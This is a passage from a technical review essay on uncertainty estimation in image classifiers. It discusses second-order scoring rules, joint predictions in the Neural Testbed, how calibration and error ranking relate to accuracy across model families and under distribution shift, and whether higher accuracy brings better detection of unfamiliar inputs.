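The paper's simulation is weaker evidence than its proofs. With $\lambda$ at or near zero, the reported distribution had no spread at any sample size from 10 to 100,000, as the theory predicts. With $\lambda = 10$, its entropy fell from 9.96 bits to 4.87, and Bengs and colleagues cite the remaining uncertainty as support for their theorem. But from 100 tosses onwards, each tenfold increase lowered the entropy by 1.5 to 1.7 bits, close to the drop of about 1.66 bits for an ordinary Bayesian posterior. The simulation therefore seems to have applied the penalty once to the whole dataset,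 whereas the theorem applies it to every label. The simulation shows that the choice of $\lambda$ sets the level of uncertainty, but not that uncertainty persists however much data there is.

The theory implies that an evidential network's total "evidence" need not reflect how much data it was trained on. Suppose two species are equally hard to identify, but the training set has ten pictures of one and a million of the other. A network flexible enough to minimise the loss everywhere would output the same total evidence for both. Real networks share weights between inputs and don't reach that minimum everywhere, so their evidence may still be lower on unfamiliar pictures. Finding out whether it is lower requires experiments, because a low loss can't show this.

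### Can a better scoring rule help?

In a follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could do for second-order distributions what proper scoring rules do for ordinary probabilities. Let $L(R,y)$ be any score that compares a reported distribution $R$ with one label $y$. If the learner's actual belief is $Q$, with average class probabilities $\bar p$, then the expected score is

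$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}\Bigl[\sum_k p_k\,L(R,k)\Bigr] = \sum_k \bar p_k\,L(R,k)$$

Only the average of $Q$ affects the result. Models F and U have the same average, so any report has the same expected score under either belief. A strictly proper rule would need F's report to score better under F's belief and U's report to score better under U's, which is impossible.

Their January 2023 preprint makes the stronger claim that if the loss meets either of two conditions, honest reporting sometimes fails even to tie for the best score. This seems to go too far. With two classes, the Brier score of the average prediction meets the first condition, yet honest reporting ties for the best expected score with every other report that has the same average. Still, the failure of strict propriety is enough to show that a good score on single labels doesn't validate the spread. Bengs and colleagues conclude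 that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty the model reports.

The argument holds only if each label is scored separately. Scoring two flips of the same coin together avoids this limit, as the joint loss of Models F and U shows.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a criterion that still relies on single labels. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs given the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the label matches that distribution's average. This can catch some of the grouping loss that ordinary calibration misses. For example, if an ensemble gives two groups of inputs the same average, but its members agree on one group and disagree on the other, the criterion checks each group separately.

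The criterion still can't separate F from U. If half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, flipping each coin once gives about half heads, so both models pass. Both would also pass on a bag of fair coins. This is consistent with the same paper's theorem that the spread of an epistemically calibrated model carries no information about the label beyond what the average gives.

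Hoarau also discusses a position paper from February 2026 that calls popular methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias, the error that remains in the average prediction. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions agree, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low.

### The Neural Testbed

The coin example shows that models with the same single predictions can differ in their joint predictions. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters for common methods. For each problem, they randomly drew a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, which maps a point in the plane to logits for two classes. They divided the logits by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 to set the amount of noise, then drew labels from the resulting probabilities.

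They trained seven methods, which they call agents, on sets of 1 to 1,000 labelled points. They then scored predictions for one new label and for ten new labels at different points. The score is the KL divergence from the true probabilities, so an agent whose predictions matched the generating network's would score zero.

| Agent | Accuracy | ECE | Error on one label | Error on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
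| Plain network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Bayes by backprop is a type of Bayesian neural network. A hypermodel generates the weights of many networks from a random input. Langevin sampling draws weights from an approximate posterior by adding noise during training. It was the best agent on both kinds of prediction but took orders of magnitude more computation than its competitors. Prior functions are fixed random networks added to the members of an ensemble. These functions keep the members' predictions different where there is little data.

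The highest error on one label is only about 7% above the lowest, compared with 45% for ten labels. Adding prior functions to an ensemble barely changed its error on one label but lowered its error on ten by a quarter. That ensemble made the second-best joint predictions, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE in the table, so someone choosing by either measure would have rejected it.

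The team tuned each agent on a combination of the one-label and ten-label errors, so the table doesn't show the effect of tuning on single predictions alone. The problems also suit the agents unusually well, because the network that generated the data has the same design as the plain network. The near-tie on single predictions may not hold on other data.

### Decisions that depend on learning

Joint predictions matter most when an early result can change a later choice. In an example from Osband and colleagues, a player earns a point for each head and can choose between two coins. One is fair, and the other lands either always heads or always tails, with equal chance. Over 100 flips, the fair coin earns an average of 50 points. If the player instead tries the unknown coin first, keeps it if it lands heads and switches to the fair coin if it lands tails, the average rises to 74.75. A model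 that only gives single predictions assigns each coin a 50% chance of heads, which gives the player no reason to try the unknown one.

They tested this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of 1,000 actions and learns only the reward of the action it chose. The agents used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model from the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action under that model. Over 50,000 steps, the shortfall in reward correlated strongly with the ten-label error but not significantly with the one-label error.

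That contrast partly reflects the choice of agents. The team left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow, and the other six agents had one-label errors between 0.128 and 0.130, too narrow a range to correlate much with anything. An agent with a much higher one-label error might well have made worse decisions. But the result shows that agents with nearly the same one-label error can differ greatly in how well they explore. The rankings on joint error and on reward stayed much the same when the team changed the generating network's activation function or width.

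*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model can have a small single-prediction loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing in some problem. It also shows that if a model's joint loss, which scores its predictions of several labels together, is small enough, its decisions are close to the best possible in any problem whose rewards depend on those labels.

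The same paper proposes a cheaper way to make joint predictions. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input $z$ and averages over it:

$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat p(y_t \mid x_t, z)$$

For Model U, $z$ would select one of the two possible biases and keep it for every flip. The epinet implements this idea with a small network that reads the internal features of an existing network and adds a $z$-dependent correction to its logits. On ImageNet, adding an epinet hardly changed a network's classification error or single-prediction loss, but it lowered the network's joint loss below that of a 100-network ensemble. The network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two members of that ensemble.

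### A check on Laplace methods

A Bayesian method doesn't automatically give good joint predictions. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around a trained network's weights, with a width that depends on how sharply the training loss curves there. The linearised version treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, which turns the model into a Gaussian process.

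*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tested two Laplace variants on seven problems from the Neural Testbed. With KL error scaled so that a uniform guess scores 1, a plain network scored 0.391, an ensemble 0.381, and the Laplace variants 0.567 and 0.643. All four had accuracies between 91.5% and 91.6%, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed the difference.

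These results are preliminary, and the errors of the plain network and the ensemble have wide margins (about ±0.17). The team doesn't report a separate single-prediction loss for these problems, so the Laplace variants may have had worse single predictions too, in which case held-out loss could have caught the problem. The paper's main experiments are more favourable to Laplace methods, which matched or beat a standard Gaussian process when used to choose which point to evaluate next in three optimisation problems.

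### When single predictions are enough

Many applications don't need to separate ignorance from noise, so it doesn't matter for them that held-out loss can't. If a decision affects one case and its cost depends only on that case's label, the expected cost of action $a$ is $\sum_k \bar p_k\,\text{cost}(a,k)$, which depends only on the average prediction. Suppose again that checking a case costs 1 and acting on a wrong answer costs 50. A picture with a 50% chance of showing a wildebeest should go to a person, whether the picture is blurred or the network has rarely seen a wildebeest.

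Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, support this reply for selective prediction. They found that total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss the user wants to reduce, was the best score for deciding which cases to withhold. Mutual information, an epistemic measure, was best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and a different epistemic measure was best for active learning, where the model selects the examples a person should label next. The source of the uncertainty matters in active learning because labelling more blurred pictures would do little to improve the model.

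The difference between ignorance and noise can also matter when a user relies on many answers at once. Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 20 mistakes is about 1 in 1,000. If all the answers depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether a new camera records colours correctly, there could be a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong. The individual predictions and the expected number of mistakes are the same in both cases.

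## Are more accurate classifiers better calibrated and better at ranking their errors?

An accurate classifier can, in principle, have poor confidence estimates. Accuracy could still substitute for testing those estimates directly if it reliably predicted their quality among the classifiers developers actually train. Researchers have looked for such a pattern in collections ranging from six networks to more than 100,000, nearly all of them image classifiers.

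### The overconfident networks of 2017

A 2005 study found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. To see whether this still held, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet (residual network) on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

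They then varied one feature of a network at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider could lower its error but substantially increased its ECE. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals passing between layers, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, continued to improve calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The team didn't claim to have shown what causes miscalibration.

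They also followed one ResNet through its training. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), test error and test loss both dropped. The loss then rose again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer tracking only accuracy would have missed that the network's probabilities were getting worse.

These results describe the networks of their time. Later studies don't support the general rule many readers drew from them, that more accurate networks are more overconfident.

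### Better families, and trade-offs inside them

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, which are sets of models with the same basic design and training, usually in several sizes. Two of the newest families, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters of older image networks. ViT instead treats an image as a sequence of patches. Both families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than older networks, including those Guo and colleagues had measured.

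Within most families, however, larger models made fewer mistakes but had a higher ECE. This pattern became clear after the team applied temperature scaling to every model. For example, a large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Only one family, trained on images with social-media hashtags as labels, improved on both measures as its models grew.

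Longer pretraining had a similar effect to increasing model size. Across separate runs of different lengths, it cut one large ResNet's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Using more pretraining images also improved accuracy, but had no consistent effect on calibration. A smaller ResNet had an ECE of about 1.8% with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images.

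These losses in calibration are small, and Minderer and colleagues argue that the gains in accuracy usually outweigh them. They calculated the total penalty for using each model when a user can withhold low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. In most realistic settings, the more accurate model of a pair had the lower total, even when the other had the lower ECE. This is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model, though it doesn't show that its probabilities are good enough to rely on.

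Differences of one or two points in ECE are also hard to measure. Dividing the team's 40,000 test images into 100 equal-sized bins gives 400 predictions each. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the observed accuracy in a bin of that size will differ from its confidence by chance, on average by about 1.8 points when the true accuracy is 70% and 0.9 points when it is 95%. ECE counts these gaps as calibration error, so using many bins raises the measured ECE of every model, but less for accurate ones. In one set of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between accuracy and ECE.

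### Error ranking in 523 classifiers

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from public collections, using the top softmax probability as each model's confidence. They measured calibration with ECE and error ranking with the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. They also calculated the largest coverage at which each model could reach a required accuracy.

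Their extreme case of good ranking with poor calibration is an imaginary stock-market model that is right only 40% of the time, but gives a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who traded only when the confidence was 0.6 would never lose money. Yet a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.95 has a better loss, Brier score and ECE.

Among the real models, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.03. This correlation is 1 when the two measures rank the models identically, −1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between ECE and accuracy was also close to zero.

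The correlations within families were often strong, but some were positive and others negative. In the table, a positive number means that the more accurate models in a family also tended to be better at ranking errors or better calibrated.

| Family | Models | Accuracy and error ranking | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
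| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

Fifteen families have at least ten models. More accurate models ranked their errors better in eight of these families and worse in seven, and they were better calibrated in six and worse calibrated in nine. They were better on both measures in only four families. Some of these figures come from few models and would probably change with a larger sample, but there is no sign of a consistent direction across families.

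The two XCiT rows show how much the training method matters. Both contain transformers of the same design, but the developers trained one group with distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs. This changed the correlation between accuracy and error ranking from clearly negative to positive. Across matched pairs of models, distillation improved AUROC and ECE more than any other training method that Galil and colleagues compared, even when the imitated network scored much worse on both.

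One ViT was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. EfficientNetV2-XL, a large convolutional network, had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models and could not reach either accuracy at any confidence threshold. Raising the threshold helps only if most mistakes fall below it, and more than 5% of this network's most confident answers were wrong.

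A difference in overall accuracy can't explain this failure, because EfficientNetV2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer that exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%. Someone who needed 95% accuracy and could leave half of the images to a person would therefore have done better with the less accurate model. A model can still be both accurate and good at ranking its errors. The model with the highest AUROC, a large ViT, was the fourth most accurate of the 523.

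### Changing the ranking without changing the answers

A model's error ranking can also change while its accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling can cause this when there are many classes, but not when there are only two, because with two it keeps the confidences in the same order. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes processes two images. In the first, the top class leads every other class by 8 logits. In the second, the top class leads one other class by 3 logits, and the rest are too far behind to matter.

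| Temperature | Confidence on first image | Confidence on second image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.749 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

At a temperature of 1, the 999 low-scoring classes together receive a quarter of the probability, so the network is less confident about the first image than the second. Halving the temperature reduces their share to almost zero, and the network becomes more confident about the first image.

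Temperature scaling usually improved AUROC in Galil and colleagues' collection of models, with the gains concentrated in models that needed a temperature below 1. Models that needed a temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence, more often got worse at ranking their errors. A developer who recalibrates a model therefore has to measure again how well it ranks its errors.

Monte Carlo dropout had a more consistent effect. Galil and colleagues compared it with ordinary softmax confidence on a group of older convolutional networks, using entropy over 30 runs as the uncertainty score. Accuracy fell by 0.22 percentage points at most, but AUROC fell by between 0.7 and 2.3 points in every network. An accuracy check would have missed nearly all of the damage. (The same authors report that this method does well at detecting new classes, which is a different task.)

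### Thousands of searched architectures

Public collections contain mainly models that somebody thought worth releasing, and this selection might hide a relationship that exists among networks in general. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this selection by using a search space, a systematic catalogue of small convolutional networks that differ in their connections or layer widths. It measured the calibration of 39,234 architectures, each trained on three datasets, for a total of 117,702 trained networks.

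Tao and colleagues found that among CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones were better calibrated. They found no clear pattern across all the CIFAR-10 networks with different connections, which included weak ones. They conclude that higher accuracy accompanies better calibration only among architectures that perform well.

Arithmetic may explain part of the pattern above 90%. A consistently overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so the highest possible ECE falls from 10% to 5% as accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Networks that were nearly certain of every answer would show the same correlation, even though their confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

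An architecture's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 didn't correlate with its rank on a reduced version of ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate architectures the correlation was negative. Making networks wider had little effect on ECE on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet. A developer therefore can't assume that an architecture that is well calibrated on a public benchmark will also be well calibrated when trained on their own data.

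Tao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a network's ECE before and after temperature scaling. Much of the difference in ECE between unscaled models comes from overall overconfidence or underconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Ranking the models by the remaining calibration error gives a different order.

### Newer models with too little confidence

The most accurate models in a more recent comparison were underconfident, unlike Guo and colleagues' overconfident ResNet. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). ViT counts as an older design here, although it was one of the newer ones in Minderer and colleagues' study.

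On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but had higher expected calibration error (ECE) because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%, making the more accurate model slightly better calibrated.

Six models are too few to establish a trend, and Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Minderer and colleagues had already seen underconfidence in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, and suspected label smoothing, a training technique that sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Their experiments showed that label smoothing lowers confidence overall. Whatever the cause in the newer models, high accuracy implies neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, so a user who sees only the accuracy doesn't know whether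 to adjust the probabilities up or down.

### Calibration when the images change

The results so far all concern data similar to the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, so researchers can still measure calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under this kind of shift. They kept the architecture much the same and varied the method, including temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian approximations. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each.

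Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. The methods had similarly low ECEs when there was little corruption, but the ensembles were clearly better calibrated than the rest when there was more. A network with twice as many filters did no better than the original at medium and high intensities, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

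A temperature chosen on clean data corrects the average confidence for that data only. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, but the ECE rose sharply with further corruption. In a test on online advertising data, with some input values randomly replaced to simulate shift, the rescaled network had a worse Brier score than the original.

Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits. A Bayesian neural network had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were rotated or moved far enough. Choosing by test accuracy would have ruled out the method that performed best under shift. This result didn't hold on other datasets, as the same method was hard to get working on ImageNet and did very badly on the advertising data. The researchers concluded that better accuracy and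 calibration on familiar data usually don't translate into better calibration under shift.

Minderer and colleagues later found a more favourable answer with a different comparison, across architectures. They identified the undominated models, meaning those for which no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated. The models that were undominated on ImageNet remained so on three collections of shifted images: new photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNetV2), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them (ImageNet-A).

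In most families, the larger models also lost less calibration as corruption increased. They were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller models on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones. The two studies are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mainly varied the uncertainty method and kept the architecture the same, while Minderer and colleagues varied the architecture and its pretraining. Results on clean data may be a fair guide for choosing an architecture but a poor one for choosing an uncertainty method.

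### A power law across harder and harder images

Minderer and colleagues also found a regular relationship between the two kinds of error. For some families, a power law fitted the data well:

$$\text{ECE} = a \times (\text{classification error})^{k}$$

The values of $a$ and $k$ differed between families, so the same error rate corresponded to different amounts of miscalibration. All families showed a strong positive correlation, though not all followed the curve closely.

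Each point on the curve is one combination of a model and a dataset, and the datasets range from clean photographs to severely corrupted ones. Much of the correlation comes from the same models making more mistakes, and becoming more miscalibrated, as the images get harder, so it is weak evidence that more accurate models are better calibrated. On clean ImageNet, the more accurate models in most families had higher ECE.

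The power law is also of limited use for deciding whether to accept a model. To predict ECE on a new kind of image, a developer would need the model's error rate on those images, which requires labels. With the same labels, they could calculate the ECE directly.

### How underconfidence cancels overconfidence

When Hekler and colleagues tested their six models on corrupted images, the older models' calibration worsened with each step in severity, as in the earlier studies. The newer models became better calibrated even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

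Let the gap be average confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive gap means overconfidence. Then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} + (\text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence})$$

Confidence usually falls less than accuracy under shift, so the term in brackets is positive. It makes an overconfident model worse and brings an underconfident one closer to zero. In this invented example, accuracy always falls by 16 points and confidence by 10:

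| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Clean gap | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 82% | 86% | +4 | 66% | 76% | +10 |
| Underconfident | 86% | 77% | −9 | 70% | 67% | −3 |
| Underconfident, then recalibrated | 86% | 86% | 0 | 70% | 76% | +6 |

The underconfident model has the smallest gap on shifted data, but its confidence responds to the shift no more than the other models' confidence does. Minderer and colleagues make the same criticism of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose confidence was low enough for heavily shifted images but too low for clean ones.

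The last row shows how recalibration can make calibration worse under shift. Temperature scaling on clean data removes underconfidence that would have offset the overconfidence caused by the shift. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 3.4 points at the fifth.

Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation. The newer models' confidence also tracked their falling accuracy more closely, and after recalibration they still had lower ECEs than the older models under severe shift. This suggests some real gain in robustness, which is easiest to see after recalibration removes the difference in initial calibration.

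The advantage didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, the two convolutional designs, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When they corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suggest that the newer models' behaviour on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, which a hospital may not be able to reproduce.

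### What an acceptance test would need

These studies measured different relationships, each relevant to a different decision. The relationship within a single training run matters for deciding when to stop training. Guo and colleagues' ResNet became more accurate while its probabilities got worse, so choosing the most accurate checkpoint does not prevent this problem.

Within a model family, the relationship between accuracy and the quality of confidence estimates matters for choosing a size. It is sometimes strong, but a developer needs to know its direction to use it. Learning the direction requires measuring the confidence estimates of several models in the family, after which the developer no longer needs accuracy as a substitute.

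A general pass mark, such as "accept any classifier with at least 85% accuracy", applies to whatever model someone submits, so it depends on how accuracy relates to the quality of uncertainty estimates across model families and training recipes. Galil and colleagues found correlations of about zero in that comparison. Minderer and colleagues' result was more encouraging but came from a smaller set of prominent designs, and four years later Hekler and colleagues found that more accurate designs had a higher ECE.

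Even a strong correlation would leave a lot of room for exceptions. Among the families with at least ten models, the highest correlation between accuracy and error ranking was 0.84, in ViTs. If the relationship were linear, the typical error in predicting a model's AUROC from its accuracy would still be 54% of what it would be without knowing the accuracy. A correlation also describes only the order of the models, so all those above an accuracy threshold could be overconfident, even if the most accurate were the least overconfident.

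On familiar data there is little reason to infer calibration or error ranking from accuracy, because the labelled images used to measure accuracy can also be used to measure ECE and AUROC without more labelling. A developer who recalibrates should still set some images aside for choosing the temperature, and an average over the whole test set can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. A substitute for direct measurement would save more work under shift, where labels are often missing. But accuracy and ECE on clean images are weak substitutes, since the methods Ovadia and colleagues tested had similar ECEs on clean images and very different ones after heavy corruption.

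## Does higher accuracy bring better detection of unfamiliar inputs?

To test whether a classifier's uncertainty score rises for classes it has no label for, developers must collect images of such classes. They could skip this work if accuracy on familiar images predicted the outcome. Several studies of image classifiers suggested that it does, but later results with a wider range of training methods conflict with those findings.

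### Evidence that better classifiers notice new classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied classifying images from known classes while flagging images from new ones. They trained a small convolutional network by three methods, including ordinary classifier training, and held back some classes to use as the new ones. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of digits (MNIST and SVHN), they trained on six classes and held back four. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, they trained on 20 and held back 180. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting the new ones.

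That figure probably overstates the link for a developer working with one dataset. Each point is one method on one dataset, and the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Ordinary softmax confidence earlier had an AUROC of 97.8% on MNIST and 57.7% on TinyImageNet (chance is 50%). Datasets that are easy to classify and easy to separate from their hidden classes raise the correlation, even if higher accuracy does not improve detection within any single dataset.

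Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the data fixed. Vaze and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers from several families on 1,000 new classes close in meaning to ImageNet's own, then on 1,000 more distant ones. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. These correlations are strong, but 0.63 still leaves about 60% of the variation in detection unexplained.

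They also made a classifier more accurate and checked whether it got better at detecting unfamiliar images, which is better evidence than a correlation. They trained the small network for longer, with stronger augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, and kept softmax confidence as the detection score. In the two CIFAR+ tests, the network learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images come from 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes.

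| Dataset | AUROC reported earlier | AUROC with better training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 94.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% |

The average gain is 13.9 points. Scoring images by the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised it to 15.6, which matched the best specialised method even after that method received the same improved training. The earlier figures come from another team's publication, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gain, but they are unlikely to explain the 25 points on TinyImageNet.

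Vaze and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They expect a more accurate model to be better calibrated, and therefore less confident about new classes, because a model that minimises a proper scoring rule is perfectly calibrated given unlimited data. But a network can be calibrated on familiar inputs and still assign very high confidence to its predictions on all others. Accuracy also did not reliably track calibration in the large collections of classifiers.

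Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, extended the comparison to 525 ImageNet classifiers. They took new classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they sorted the new classes by its average confidence on them and built 11 tests of increasing difficulty. When softmax confidence was the detection score, models that were more accurate tended to detect the new classes better, as did models that were better at ranking their own errors. Distillation consistently improved detection, and one large ViT came first at every level of difficulty.

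At the hardest level, every model performed close to chance, so a developer worried about near-OOD inputs gains little from choosing the most accurate one. For example, viceroy butterflies look very similar to monarchs, an ImageNet class, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

Some models may also have had an unfair advantage from pretraining. Vaze and colleagues point out that their ViT, which departed from the general trend, had already seen some of the supposedly new classes. The same could be true of some models in the larger comparison, since *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of that work, includes models pretrained on ImageNet-21k. If such pretraining also raises accuracy, it would produce a correlation between accuracy and detection that wouldn't hold for classes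 new to every model.

According to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied how wrong training labels affect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on small datasets, and found that higher accuracy again went with better detection. But the relationship came almost entirely from familiar images that the network had classified correctly. They therefore suspected that detectors mostly separate correct predictions from everything else, and confuse the network's mistakes with unfamiliar inputs.

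### Detecting mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs

The suspicion is easy to express as arithmetic. A randomly chosen familiar image is one that the model classifies correctly with probability $a$, its accuracy. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first term compares unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the model classifies correctly, and the second compares them with familiar ones that it misclassifies. If a detector scores higher on the first term than on the second, higher accuracy raises the total even when neither term improves.

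Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts for 21 detectors, three of which show how much the results can differ. The first is softmax confidence. The second, KNN, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. The third, GRAM, compares statistics of the features at several layers with those of training images. The last column shows how much AUROC would rise, according to the formula, if accuracy rose by ten points and both parts stayed the same.

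| Detector | Right vs unfamiliar | Wrong vs unfamiliar | Right vs wrong | Gain from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% | 2.3 points |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% | 0.5 points |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% | 0 points |

Softmax confidence is good at finding mistakes because it tends to be low on them, but this also makes them hard to distinguish from unfamiliar images. Most of the evidence for a positive correlation between accuracy and detection comes from this score or close relatives of it, so part of the correlation arises simply because more accurate models make fewer mistakes. This may also help explain why, across almost the same collection of models, accuracy was related to the detection of new classes but not to error ranking.

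Whether the confusion does harm depends on how flagged images are used. If a person checks every flagged camera-trap picture, it makes no difference whether the network has misclassified a zebra or been shown an antelope species it wasn't trained on, since both pictures need checking. If the purpose is to alert ecologists to species missing from the list, misclassified zebras are false alarms. GRAM would be the better choice there, but it detects ordinary mistakes only at chance level, and none of these scores is good at detecting both mistakes and unfamiliar species.

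### One network, 56 training recipes

Vaze and Galil compared networks of many designs and sizes. Size alone may improve both classification and detection, in which case other ways of raising accuracy might not help detection. Krumpl and colleagues therefore compared 56 versions of the same network, a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The training recipes differed, and none was designed for OOD detection. Twenty-two used different kinds of data augmentation, 15 used adversarial training, seven used contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, and ten combined several changes intended to raise accuracy. The other two versions were a network trained with the original recipe and one whose spatial filters were random and never trained.

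The team tested 21 detectors on every network, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from new classes resembling ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns. They tuned any adjustable detector settings on separate data containing familiar and unfamiliar images. This makes the comparison fairer because default settings usually suit networks trained in the ordinary way.

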